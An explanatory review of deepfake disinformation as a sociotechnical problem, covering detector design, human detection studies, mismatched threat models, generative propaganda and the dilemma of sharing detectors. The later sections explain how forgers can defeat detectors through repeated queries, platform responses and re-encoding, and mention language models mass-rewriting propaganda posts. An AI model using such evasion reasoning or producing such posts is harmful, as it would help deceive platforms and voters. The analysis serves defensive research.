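# Deepfake disinformation as a sociotechnical problem: detection, explanation and the effect of countermeasures

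## Deepfakes, detectors and what a sociotechnical analysis examines

A deepfake is an image, recording or video generated or altered with AI so that it appears to show something that did not happen. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user published intimate material fabricated with face-swapping software. The techniques now include fitting a speaker's lips to new words, cloning a voice, and generating a whole scene from a written prompt. Cropping or colour-correcting an image with AI does not make it a deepfake. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, draw the line at media plausible enough to create "a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where".

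Academic definitions are still based largely on the 2017 case. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 papers. It found that 95.3% of the papers described transferring one identity onto another, and only 5.9% covered wholly invented people. A generated video of a flooded city with nobody recognisable in it fits neither description well.

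Synthetic media also has legitimate uses, which 16.7% of those papers discussed. Researchers can train medical software on artificial scans that expose no patient data, teachers can use recreations of historical figures in lessons, and publishers can adapt material for people with sensory or cognitive impairments. Liu and colleagues call these benefits largely theoretical so far. They still matter for detection, because media that a tool correctly identifies as AI-generated may not be deceptive.

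Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive or harm, and people can create it without AI. Paris and Donovan (2019), in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, coined the term "cheap fake" for manipulations that use simpler methods, such as cutting, slowing or miscaptioning genuine footage. One example in the Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry is real footage of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed intoxicated.

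### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector is software that uses traces in a file to estimate whether AI generated or altered it. Developers start with a large set of examples, each labelled genuine or synthetic. They usually split videos into frames, often crop the frames to the face, and pass them through a neural network that gives each frame a score. At first the scores are close to random. Training then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, over many thousands of examples, so that synthetic examples score a little higher and genuine ones a little lower.

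Some detectors use a network trained to pick up any differences between real and fake examples, while others look for a particular kind of trace. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) describes detectors that look for the seam where a swapped-in face meets the original head, unusual frequency patterns, the faint colour changes that blood flow causes in skin, or speech that does not match the lips.

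A detector outputs a score, often between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold and treats any clip that scores above it as synthetic. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the clip is fake only if the developers have calibrated the scores on similar material.

A false positive is a genuine item that a detector flags as synthetic, and a false negative is a synthetic item that it labels genuine. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are synthetic. Precision is the share of flagged items that are synthetic, and it can be poor even for an accurate detector when the base rate is low.

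A detector's accuracy also depends on how closely new material resembles its training examples. Researchers often measure accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Erokhin and Komendantova report that Xception, a widely used baseline detector, had an average AUC of 0.945 on the kind of data it was trained on and 0.772 on other datasets.

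### Verifying a clip by other means

Artifact detection checks a video by searching the file for traces of synthesis. Journalists and fact-checkers also have methods that do not depend on how the file was made.

They can look for the source footage. A reverse image search on a few frames may turn up the original speech, in which the politician's lips form different words, or show that a video of an explosion said to have happened yesterday is six years old. They can check the clip against other information, such as where the speaker was that day, what the weather was, and whether the shop signs match the street named in the caption. They can also look for other recordings of the same event. Several people normally film an explosion in a city centre, so it is suspicious if only one clip exists.

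These methods catch cheap fakes, which artifact detection usually cannot, since a miscaptioned video contains no synthetic traces. They can also show that a recording is genuine when someone has sharpened it with AI and a detector might flag it. But they take time and need something to compare against. A leaked audio recording of a private conversation may have no second recording or public schedule to check it against, so the file's own traces may be most of the evidence.

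### What people can tell unaided

Most people who come across a clip only watch it and form an impression. As of late 2026, that impression is a poor guide to whether a short video is generated.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on clips of a single person speaking in public, a format that suits political disinformation. The fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips and could replay each one up to ten times. They caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real videos. The same people caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections built largely from older face-manipulation methods.

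The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes somewhat further than its data. Participants called 52.6% of synthetic clips fake but only 24.0% of genuine ones, so they could still partly tell the two apart, with an accuracy of about 64% on an even mix. The subtitle does hold for one generator, LTX 2.3, a model with downloadable weights. When it animated the first frame of a real video, people called the result fake 25.2% of the time, almost the same rate as for real footage. Several automated detectors did comparatively well on those clips, which suggests that they were using traces people cannot see.

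Results for crisis footage are similar. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, showed 20 reviewers real and generated scenes of events such as wars and disasters. On average, the reviewers judged 60.3% of the generated videos and 22.8% of the real ones to be generated. The detection rate varied widely by generator, from 75.8% for the easiest to spot to 40.7% for Seedance 2.0. About 4% of the generated videos reviewed (633) fooled all five people who judged them.

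Wary viewers also reject genuine recordings. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people with no professional background in AI or video to judge 36 silent clips. The participants identified 43% of the videos that Google's Veo 3 had generated from text, and wrongly called 36% of the real clips AI-generated. They misjudged about half of the real clips of natural scenery. The sample was small, with only six clips from each generation method.

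Fake still images from newer generators are not always harder to detect. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on photorealistic faces. Before any training, participants judging one image at a time were right 57% to 58% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020. Their accuracy was 88% to 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 2024 model, and 75% to 82% with GPT-5's image generator. The newer images tended to look too polished, which untrained people notice. However, the study used unedited images, and retouching could remove some of that polish. Short lessons on one generator's typical flaws raised accuracy in most conditions, and a follow-up five months later found no significant decline.

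Sound and familiarity may help people recognise deepfakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 short clips of public figures, with audio. Participants correctly judged 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real videos, and were equally confident about both. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) also included sound in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, but found first-viewing accuracy of only 63.3% and 59.5% on two older datasets, and people overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Viewers also differ in their access to the soundtrack. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing participants were 76.4% accurate, compared with 88.0% for hearing participants, mainly because they mistook more authentic clips for fakes.

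These percentages do not show a trend, because the clips, the viewers and the mix of real and fake all differ. They are consistent with the broader evidence, though. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people detect deepfakes about as well as chance.

Software detects deepfakes better than people do on some videos and worse on others. Hashmi and colleagues cite earlier detectors that scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on one of their two sets of videos, far above their human participants. In *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, 200 people were more accurate than 95 detectors on ordinary phone footage, at 0.784 against 0.537. The people tended to miss high-quality fakes, while the detectors tended to flag authentic videos as fake. This difference is the best argument for combining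 people with detectors, and a reason to study how to combine them.

### One clip, from upload to audience

A sociotechnical analysis examines the people, institutions and software that handle a piece of media, along with the incentives and rules that connect them. Erokhin and Komendantova report that researchers and practitioners increasingly treat deepfake defence as an "end-to-end socio-technical system problem", not only a classification problem.

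Suppose a video appears on a social network two days before an election. It shows an election official announcing that the polling stations in one district have closed, which the official never said.

Deepfakes become harder to detect once they are uploaded, because the platform compresses and shrinks the file and other users download it, add a caption and post it again. Liang and colleagues simulated this by re-encoding videos, halving their resolution, lowering the frame rate and adding a fake news badge. AI models fine-tuned for detection flagged on average 46.0% of the generated videos before these changes and 1.4% afterwards. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips reduced the share flagged from 29.9% to 14.0%, even though the badge altered nothing in the scene. Copies of the election video may also spread through encrypted messaging apps, where the platform cannot run a detector.

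Even if the detector handles all this and gives the clip a high score, somebody has to decide which uploads to scan and how high a score must be before anyone acts. A platform that scans only videos with many views will reach this clip late. The local newspaper could debunk it fastest but may have no access to the detector. The detector's owner may have reason to restrict access, because a forger can use the same tool to test and improve a fake.

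The score then reaches a reviewer, perhaps a contract moderator with a long queue, who must decide what a number such as 0.83 means. The reviewer may accept a wrong score because it looks scientific or dismiss a correct one because the video looks fine. A heatmap or a written reason might help the reviewer judge the score, or might only make it more persuasive. A reviewer who does not speak the official's language, or does not know who runs elections in that district, has little basis for questioning the software's result.

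If the reviewer agrees with the detector, the platform may label the video "Made with AI". Viewers who see the label learn how the video was made, but not whether the polling stations are closed. The platform may also label one copy and miss forty others, or add the label after most of the district has watched the video.

The last step is the audience's response to the label. Some viewers will not notice it and some will not believe it. Others will conclude that video cannot be trusted, which helps any politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Gazis and colleagues list this "liar's dividend" among the harms that remain after a fake has been debunked. Some voters may still have stayed at home even though the detector was right about the election video.

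### Who studies the whole chain

The Partnership on AI and WITNESS appear often in this field. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, civil-society groups, media organisations and universities. WITNESS is a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, so it has an interest both in exposing fakes and in protecting real footage from false claims that it is fake.

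Much of the academic work appears at four conferences: FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency in computing), AIES (AI, ethics and society), CHI (the main conference on human-computer interaction) and CSCW (how groups work through computers). Chen and Goh presented their study at CHI. Researchers who build detectors mostly publish in computer vision and security instead, and usually report how well a classifier separates real files from fake ones.

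Even when a deepfake classifier works, a sociotechnical analysis examines who should have access to it, since both journalists and forgers can learn from it. It also examines how explanations affect the reviewers who read them, and whether countermeasures have reduced harm. The answers depend partly on which deepfakes the designers of each defence meant to stop.

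## Which deepfakes the defences were designed for

Before developers train a detector, someone has to decide what it should catch. That decision is called a threat model, and it specifies who the attacker is, what they produce, how it spreads and whom it harms. It determines which training examples the developers need, how fast the detector must work, where it runs and who acts on the result.

The fake announcement about closed polling stations is a fairly convenient case for detection. A stranger posts it in public, genuine footage of the official exists for comparison, and the platform can examine the finished file on its own servers. A phone call in the cloned voice of someone's grandson, asking for bail money, leaves no file. Software would have to follow live speech over a compressed phone line and warn the listener within seconds. It would also have to judge whether the speaker is the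 grandson, which is a different task from judging whether a recording is synthetic. If a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate and sends it to an encrypted group chat, a detector would have to run on a phone rather than the platform's servers, and its developers could not lawfully collect real examples of such images to train it on.

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that researchers prepared for something like the election video, while most of the harm came from cloned voices and fake intimate images. According to the paper, the main obstacle to effective defence is this mismatch, not the quality of the detectors.

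### The threat model of 2017–2019

The first deepfakes put celebrities' faces into pornography. According to Raza, detection researchers took up the face-swapping technique and the famous victims but left out the sexual abuse. FaceForensics++, a dataset from 2019, set the pattern with a curated collection of manipulated face videos and a single task, telling real from fake. Celeb-DF and the dataset from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge followed in 2020 with the same task. Researchers use shared datasets with fixed tests, called benchmarks, to compare methods.

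Legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, warned of dangers to privacy, democracy and national security. Their article was much broader than the benchmarks, and broader than Raza suggests by saying that they illustrated these dangers with public figures. Its abstract mentions the exploitation, intimidation and sabotage of individuals and businesses before democracy. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, one of its examples is a fake compromising video of a top draft pick, released just before the draft.

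Deepfakes were already being used for sexual abuse while researchers were building the benchmarks. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography. Raza's subtitle, "We Built Detectors for a Threat That Didn't Arrive", therefore describes only part of the mistake, because the benchmarks also left out the most common use of the technology.

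Facebook's challenge shows how practical choices can determine a threat model. *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability* (Jacobsen, 2024) describes how the company, now called Meta, launched it in September 2019 with Microsoft and several universities and offered $500,000 in prize money. An executive said that the company had to identify manipulated content before it went viral, which assumes that the attacker posts in public. Facebook needed a large dataset, but the people shown in earlier ones might not have agreed to have their faces manipulated. The organisers therefore paid more than 3,500 actors to be filmed and swapped their faces, which gave participants 115,000 training videos. This was a reasonable way to address consent, but it meant that the 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models designed for face swaps in finished videos of consenting people.

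Later benchmarks added newer generators and harder examples but kept the same task. Of the 13 widely cited ones Raza reviewed, none requires detectors to give a verdict while the audio or video is still playing, and none tests them on material from messaging apps.

### What detection researchers worked on

To measure the effect on research, Raza searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly papers, with 40 keyword queries. Filtering the 13,159 results by topic, citations and venue left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025. A program scored each title and abstract against lists of weighted keywords and put the paper in the category with the highest score. It placed 49 papers outside the named threats, including surveys and work on watermarking. The other 389 divide as follows.

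| Threat | Papers (of 389) | Benchmarks (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video of public figures | 276 (71.0%) | 10 |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 (28.5%) | 3 |
| Intimate imagery made by peers | 1 | 0 |
| Media spread through private messaging | 1 | 0 |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0 |

Even the audio papers are of limited use against scam calls, because nearly all of them test pre-recorded speech.

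Nobody checked the program's labels against a hand-labelled sample, but Raza offers two other safeguards. When a paper scored equally in two categories, the program chose the rarer one, which works against Raza's thesis. Raza also reports that if every low-confidence label had wrongly favoured public-figure video, that category would still hold roughly half of the 389 papers. The published percentages suggest a smaller fall. Only 7.8% of the 438 labels, about 34 papers, were low-confidence, and removing them all would leave that category with about 62%. But this check covers only low-confidence labels, and keyword rules can also assign wrong labels with high confidence.

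The category's name is a bigger problem than its size, because Raza's table describes only two of the ten "public-figure" benchmarks as showing public figures or celebrities. Three used actors, including the one from Facebook's challenge, and the rest are collections of manipulated faces, some of them still images. Papers that test on these datasets are normally put in the same category, so the 71.0% is better evidence of a focus on faces than on politicians. The benchmark count also leaves out ASVspoof, the main audio-only family, on the grounds that researchers usually class it as "anti-spoofing" rather than deepfake detection.

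A detector trained on actors' faces might also work on a classmate's. Raza looked for papers that had trained detectors on the face benchmarks and tested them on intimate imagery, live phone audio or messaging-app content, and found none. That result was likely because almost no suitable test sets exist. Nobody in this literature has tested whether detectors transfer to such content, so Raza's result is not evidence that they fail.

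The search also returned few papers from FAccT, CHI and the main security conferences, where researchers are more likely to write about victims' needs, platform policy and misuse. Raza's count is therefore much more representative of people who build classifiers than of people who study how others use them. Within those limits, the ranking is secure because no plausible labelling error would close the gap between 276 papers and two.

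### Disinformation beside fraud and intimate imagery

Raza compares this distribution with records of harm from 2022 to 2026. The paper concludes that intimate imagery, voice-clone fraud and material shared between peers cause most of the damage, and reports no documented case in which a fake video changed the result of a 2024 election. The sources broadly support this argument, but several of the figures are weaker than they look.

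One main example of intimate deepfakes is the wave that reached more than 500 South Korean schools in 2024. Over 80% of the identified suspects were minors, and the images spread mainly through encrypted messaging. Raza refers to thousands of victims, but the headline of one of the two news reports the paper cites gives an education ministry count of 799 students and 31 teachers.

The other main evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that combats child sexual abuse imagery. Raza plots the number of AI-generated abuse videos the IWF assessed, which rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) also reports that the total for images and videos together grew by 14% to 8,029, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. The 260-fold rise in videos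 is therefore a misleading summary of the hotline's 2025 findings, which largely reflect a move from stills to video.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) put 65% of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. But AI-generated videos were about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos listed in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. IWF analysts also describe offenders on dark-web forums, so its totals cannot be used to work out how much of the material came from classmates or other peers.

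The fraud figures have similar problems. Raza cites reported losses "in the billions" and complaints that have grown more than tenfold. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, lists 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Its table for victims over 60 marks the AI category as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Raza's statement that the FBI has flagged such cases since 2022. "AI-related" also includes text from chatbots and fake dating profiles. The real total may be higher, since the FBI says many victims do not realise AI was involved.

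The breakdown of those losses also complicates Raza's categories. Family-emergency scams, in which a caller may imitate a relative's voice, account for a little over $5 million. Investment scams account for $632 million, and the FBI says some use fake video and voices of celebrities and chief executives. These deepfakes imitate public figures to steal money, not to change votes. A good detector of such videos where the advertisements appear might prevent more financial loss than a voice-clone alarm.

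Papers, complaints, dollars, videos and schools have no common unit. Raza plots some of them on one logarithmic scale and compares how fast they rise, but a steep rise from a base of 13 shows little about the size of a harm. Raza also applies different standards, counting every abuse video as harm but judging political video by whether a fake changed an election result. A fake that kept some voters at home without changing the result would not count. Statistics on intimate imagery also omit deepfakes that only their maker has seen, though Kirkpatrick argues that making a sexual deepfake wrongs the person shown even if nobody else ever sees it.

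Fraud and sexual abuse have large numbers of documented victims, and detection researchers have hardly worked on the forms that Raza describes. The evidence does not show how much harm disinformation does relative to fraud and sexual abuse, or how a research budget should be divided.

### Why the mismatch persists, and whether it matters

Raza blames incentives more than ignorance. A researcher who tests a new detector on FaceForensics++ can compare its score with dozens of earlier ones, and reviewers know how to interpret it. Someone who studies scam calls has to build a dataset, justify the test and find something to compare the results with before the work looks like a contribution.

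Ethical and legal limits on data have the same effect. Researchers can share manipulated videos of faces fairly freely, but they cannot share intimate images of victims or collect child abuse imagery at all. Telephone companies and police hold most recordings of scam calls. Data is therefore easiest to get for the kinds of deepfake that have few victims. Researchers could instead send a detector to an organisation that lawfully holds the material and receive only the results, but Raza considers such arrangements underdeveloped.

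Publicity adds to the imbalance. One fake video of a head of state can lead to international coverage, hearings and new research funding, while thousands of fraud complaints appear in an annual summary report.

Raza answers three objections that someone who accepts the count could still raise to a change of direction. One is that researchers should concentrate on the hardest case, high-quality video of public figures from the best generators, because a detector that handles it will also handle weaker fakes. Raza replies that detectors already lose much of their accuracy between one face dataset and another, and that nobody has shown that they transfer from video to audio or from finished files to live calls. This is a good reason for doubt, and the paper proposes settling the question by running the best face detectors on small, carefully controlled sets of the neglected material.

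Raza treats detection and signed provenance records or watermarks as complements. Others argue that effort should go into provenance and watermarks because generators will always stay ahead of detectors. Raza replies that a live phone call has no signature to check and that people who make abusive images have no reason to mark them.

The remaining view is that these harms are not really deepfake problems. On this view, scams work through social pressure and abusive images through coercion and weak moderation, so the remedies are platform rules, education and policing. Raza replies that cheap generators changed the scale of both harms and brought them within reach of schoolchildren. This shows that AI contributes to the harms, but not that detection would reduce them. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her knows that it is fake, and often they do too. Raza partly concedes this, writing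 that what matters is whether victims have workable recourse. A detector helps these victims only if it leads to removal, support or punishment.

Detection suits disinformation better, because the harm usually depends on people believing the fake. Raza claims that additional effort would do more good elsewhere than on political deepfakes, but does not ask researchers to abandon them and accepts that the 2028 elections may differ from those of 2024.

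### What propagandists do with generative AI

Even within politics, the expected attack was only a small part of what people made. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on 64 hours of interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. In both countries, the researchers interviewed "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

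Defenders had expected deceptive attacks on candidates, and had set up deepfake tracking units, public training and detection tools to meet them. They saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sort what they did see by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and whether it flattered or attacked its subject:

- "Soft fakes" are obvious and flattering, such as the Indian prime minister's face on a dancing rapper.
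- "Auth fakes" are flattering but hide the use of AI, with the candidate's permission. Indian campaigns used them to dub speeches into other languages.
- "Deep roasts" are obvious attacks, such as a film scene in which two opposition leaders lament their failures.
- "Deep fakes", in the paper's narrow sense, are hidden attacks that show something that never happened.

Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and a picture can do that without fooling anyone. One consultant described making an image deliberately cartoonish because supporters who liked the message did not care whether the picture was real. In Taiwan, defenders worried more about distortion, meaning efforts to crowd out some stories and amplify others. After a government alert wrongly described a satellite as a missile, they saw bursts of AI-reworded posts about it. In this technique, which the researchers call "AIPasta", a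 language model rewrites one message many times so that the copies look like independent opinions. An Indian influencer said the variety stopped fact-checkers from noticing a paid campaign. Generative AI also let small teams work in languages they did not speak and turn text into video, which fact-checkers find harder to trace.

Creators described several limits on deception, most of them social. Some in India feared arrest or defamation claims. The founder of one AI company stopped making deepfakes for a time after a fake video of an actress caused a national scandal, and later added a visible watermark to his work. In Taiwan, people who distribute deepfakes of candidates can go to prison. Influencers also had reputations to protect, and one said nobody would hire him again if he were caught doing something shady.

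A fake must also fit what its audience already knows. The head of a Taiwanese fact-checking organisation recognised that a video of an American legislator endorsing a local party was fake because international news outlets would have covered a real endorsement. According to the interviews, deepfakes therefore appeared mainly in short periods of confusion, such as border clashes or the media blackout before a vote.

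These limits apply mainly to identifiable people who live in the country. Anonymous troll groups can discard an account, and foreign operators are beyond the reach of local courts. Technical safeguards stopped some amateurs, but skilled users avoided them by running open models on their own machines. One measure that worked was the $1 monthly fee introduced by ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service. The fee removed anonymity by tying each user to a payment account, and Indian fact-checkers saw less use of the service afterwards.

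Daepp and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements spread widely while political deepfakes stayed rare. Scammers and the makers of sexual deepfakes have no public reputation to lose. Scammers are already breaking the law, and the services that generate fake nudes often operate where the law is unclear or unenforced. A scammer may benefit from a poor fake, because sceptical people leave early and only the most trusting reply.

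The interviews are better evidence of the variety of uses than of how common each one was. Creators who speak to researchers have reason to present themselves as careful, and people who run covert operations rarely volunteer. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, and a single researcher coded all the transcripts. But the findings still expose a weakness in the threat model, because a detector that checks only whether AI made a video will flag the authorised dub and the obvious joke but miss a thousand rewritten posts that contain no fake scene.

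### The promise of detectability

Jacobsen questions the idea that machine learning can make the problem of deepfakes "knowable, tractable, and resolvable", drawing on Eyal Weizman, who studies visual evidence of state violence. Weizman says that public satellite images stopped gaining detail in the early 2000s, when they were becoming sharp enough to reveal human rights violations, so law and politics, as well as optics, determined what people could detect. Jacobsen looks for similar decisions inside deepfake detectors.

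The organisers of Facebook's deepfake detection challenge had to commission deepfakes for training data, using actors who agreed to become deepfake characters, because they could not just gather existing ones. Jacobsen concludes that real and fake are already entangled in the data. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an unaltered recording of a staged performance is still a genuine recording, and the organisers knew which files they had changed. Jacobsen also raises a more ordinary limitation, which is that a model learns from the fakes its developers thought to produce. Even the winning entry did much worse on videos from outside the challenge's dataset.

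Jacobsen's argument about thresholds is stronger. Jacobsen notes that the organisers never said what level of performance would be good enough, and argues that no natural answer exists. A platform that lowers its threshold removes more fakes but also more legitimate videos. Whether it is worse to remove a legitimate video or to leave a fake online depends on whose video it is and what happens next, so the choice of threshold is partly political even when engineers make it.

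Jacobsen's remaining concern is that detection results can seem more certain than they are. A result such as "95% likely to be human-made" looks precise, but it may come from a model that was not trained on any output from the generator in question, and readers cannot tell this from the number.

Jacobsen calls detectors necessary but insufficient, and objects to reducing every dispute about an image to real or fake because this leaves no room for parody, satire or ambiguity. As the Indian examples show, the same face-swapping tool can produce a film parody of an opposition leader and a fake confession by the same person, with the same traces in both files. No threshold on the detector's score will separate them, so a platform that wants to keep the parody and remove the confession needs someone who can recognise parody.

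## Why sharing a detector can weaken it

People at platforms and newspapers who have to tell a parody from a fake confession will want to consult a detector, but a forger can use the same tool to improve a fake.

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) named this problem in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*. The more accessible a detector is, the more easily people can circumvent it. They developed their analysis with ten people in three one-hour workshops, followed by a three-week review of the first ideas. Three worked in research and development at global media organisations, three at large technology companies and two in machine learning research. The other two were experts on human rights and the global threats of synthetic media.

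The paper's account of who could defeat which detectors is expert judgement, based on reasoning and invented characters rather than experimental attacks. It concentrates on cases where a detector passes a fake as genuine, and leaves attempts to cast doubt on real recordings for later work.

### Five levels of exposure

A detector's exposure level is how much an outsider can learn about it. Leibowicz and colleagues distinguish five levels and use fictional characters to show who benefits from each. Nation-state Nancy supplies tools to a secret military intelligence organisation and employs top machine learning researchers and security experts. Propagandist Paul is 65 and uses consumer apps to make political posts, some of them manipulated, which he shares in the 30 online groups he manages. Researcher Roberta runs a laboratory that publishes ways to defeat detectors because she believes this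 leads to better ones.

Developers expose a detector most when they publish the trained model, including its learned weights. Anyone can then run a private copy as often as they like and examine how it arrives at its scores. According to the paper, any determined adversary can defeat such a detector. Paul lacks the skill to do so, but he may not need it. In the paper's example, Roberta works on published detectors and produces a generator that beats all of them, then releases the code. A student adds it to a free video editor. Paul could easily use the editor, though people like him often do not bother because they already work with other software. Nancy builds the student's code into her government's propaganda tools. A published model therefore catches only people who make no effort to avoid detection, and it catches fewer of them once somebody has turned the research into an app.

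With open queries, the model stays on its owner's servers, but anyone can submit files and see the results, almost without limit. A platform that automatically labels synthetic uploads in effect allows open queries even if it offers no detection tool, because users can see whether their own posts are labelled. Outsiders learn only the verdict on each file they submit. Paul may give up after a few labelled posts, but Nancy's team can hide among millions of ordinary users and keep trying. The paper predicts that determined adversaries will eventually get through.

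Researchers can also publish a detector's design but withhold the trained weights. The design cannot classify files without them, so an adversary has to collect training data, pay for computing and train a copy. Paul and most hobbyists lack the resources to do this. Nancy has them, but her copy will have learned from different examples than the platform's detector, so a fake that passes one may still fail the other. Withholding the weights also hurts poorer defenders, such as a newspaper, which will probably get a weaker detector than the platform's if it trains the design on a small dataset.

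Under controlled access, approved users can submit a limited number of files to a detector that its owner hosts. In the example, Paul does not know that the tool exists, so he does not know how a newspaper keeps exposing his fakes. Only Nancy is still a threat. She has stolen a reporter's password, but when she uses the detector to check her next campaign, the owner notices the sudden rise in traffic and locks the account. The owner could not stop her this way if it had given the newspaper a copy of the model, because it could not tell whether the copy had leaked.

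A detector is least exposed when a single organisation keeps it for private use and does not reveal that it exists. Even Nancy then has nothing to test against, but the newspaper gets no help from the detector either. Secrecy also does not help a detector recognise kinds of fake it was not trained on, and the paper cites the poor results on unfamiliar videos in Facebook's challenge. It also describes a hypothetical private dashboard at Twitter that runs 15 detectors, all of which miss fakes from a new generator that inserts people into crowds. A sixteenth detector, trained for these fakes, catches two out of three. Twitter can use it to estimate how common they are, but not to label individual posts.

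The order depends on the adversary. Paul can do more with a website that accepts uploads than with a technical paper. Nancy might prefer the paper, since she can use it to train a copy of the detector and test against it privately.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Leibowicz and colleagues support their warning about open queries with a short calculation. If a detector catches 99.9% of the variants of a fake, each variant has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the tries are independent, a forger needs an average of 1 / (1 − 0.999), or 1,000, to get one variant through. The paper describes this detector as "99.9 percent accurate", but the calculation depends only on the share of fakes it catches, since its accuracy on genuine files makes no difference to the forger.

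The number of tries an attacker needs varies widely around the average of 1,000. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 693 tries, and a 5% chance of still failing after 3,000. The average rises only in proportion as the detector misses fewer fakes, from 100 tries at a catch rate of 99% to 10,000 at 99.99%, which software can still manage. A limit on queries may therefore protect the detector more than a small gain in accuracy. At ten tries a day, the chance of success on the first day is about 1%, and 1,000 tries take 100 days, long after a fake announcement about polling stations would have become useless.

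Independence between a detector's errors on variants of the same video is a strong assumption. The variants share most of their content, so a detector that catches one will often catch the others for the same reason. In an extreme case, a detector might catch every variant of nine fakes out of ten and miss 1% of the variants of the tenth, which is 0.1% of variants overall. A forger who needed one of the nine would never succeed, and one with the tenth would need 100 tries on average. A propagandist who could use any of the ten would need only about 1,000 tries in total. Correlated errors therefore protect much better against a forger who needs one particular scene than against one who can use any damaging video.

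Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they do not have to choose variants at random. If each answer from the detector helps them choose the next variant, their chances improve as they go, at a rate that depends on what the detector returns. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a numerical confidence score reveals substantially more about a detector than a "fake" or "real" label alone.

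### What a response gives away

A forger without access to a detector can still learn about it by watching what happens to a fake after release. Leibowicz and colleagues rank the possible responses to a fake by how much a forger can learn from each.

| Signal to the forger | Response |
|---|---|
| Strongest | The platform immediately removes, labels or demotes the item |
| Strong | The platform acts on the item after a delay, somebody publicly identifies it as fake, or somebody uses it as evidence against its maker offline |
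| Weak | The platform acts later against an account or group, without saying which item was responsible |
| None | The platform only tracks how much synthetic media it carries in total |

If a platform labels a fake immediately, the forger learns which file was detected and can try a changed version within minutes. The forger learns less from a delayed response, because a human reviewer or a user's complaint could also have caused it. If a platform suspends an account a week after its owner posted 200 items, the owner has to guess which of them the platform detected.

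Platform responses that tell forgers less about the detector also give viewers less protection. In the election example, an immediate label could reach voters before polling day, a suspension the following week would be too late, and a monthly statistic would help nobody in the district. Platforms cannot avoid this trade-off by building a more accurate detector, because forgers see the same label as viewers.

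The paper concludes that every use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future, particularly against adversaries like Nancy. This is slightly overstated, because on the paper's own scale purely statistical use gives no signal. The paper recommends saving the strongest detectors for broad analysis and for "nation-shaking" media, its term for content that could alter millions of lives.

### Explaining a verdict

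Anyone who publicly calls something a deepfake usually needs to give reasons. Leibowicz and colleagues observe that details about the tools and the manipulation they detected give an adversary useful information, while leaving them out may reduce trust in the claim. If the local newspaper reports only that software judged the official's announcement to be fake, sceptical readers have little reason to agree. If it identifies the suspicious few seconds and explains what is wrong with them, readers can check for themselves, but the forger also learns what to fix.

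WITNESS has examined the same conflict from the perspective of people who depend on detectors. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), its proposal for evaluating detection tools, draws on cases that fact-checkers referred to the organisation and on interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts. Fact-checkers often had trouble interpreting confidence scores. Under the proposal, developers would explain what kinds of data they trained a tool on, which manipulations it can find, when they last updated it and where in a file the manipulation occurs.

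But anlen and Wojciak accept that publishing exact training datasets and detection methods could help an attacker. As a compromise, they suggest that developers publish high-level information, such as a tool's purpose and the types of media it can analyse, but keep specific manipulation patterns and source code private. They also warn regulators that very detailed transparency requirements could weaken the tools the rules are meant to improve.

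Disclosure works fairly well for information about a tool as a whole. A fact-checker who knows that a voice detector was not trained on recordings in a certain language can give less weight to its results in that language. A forger who knows this can choose that language, but withholding the information would leave honest users relying on results that mean very little.

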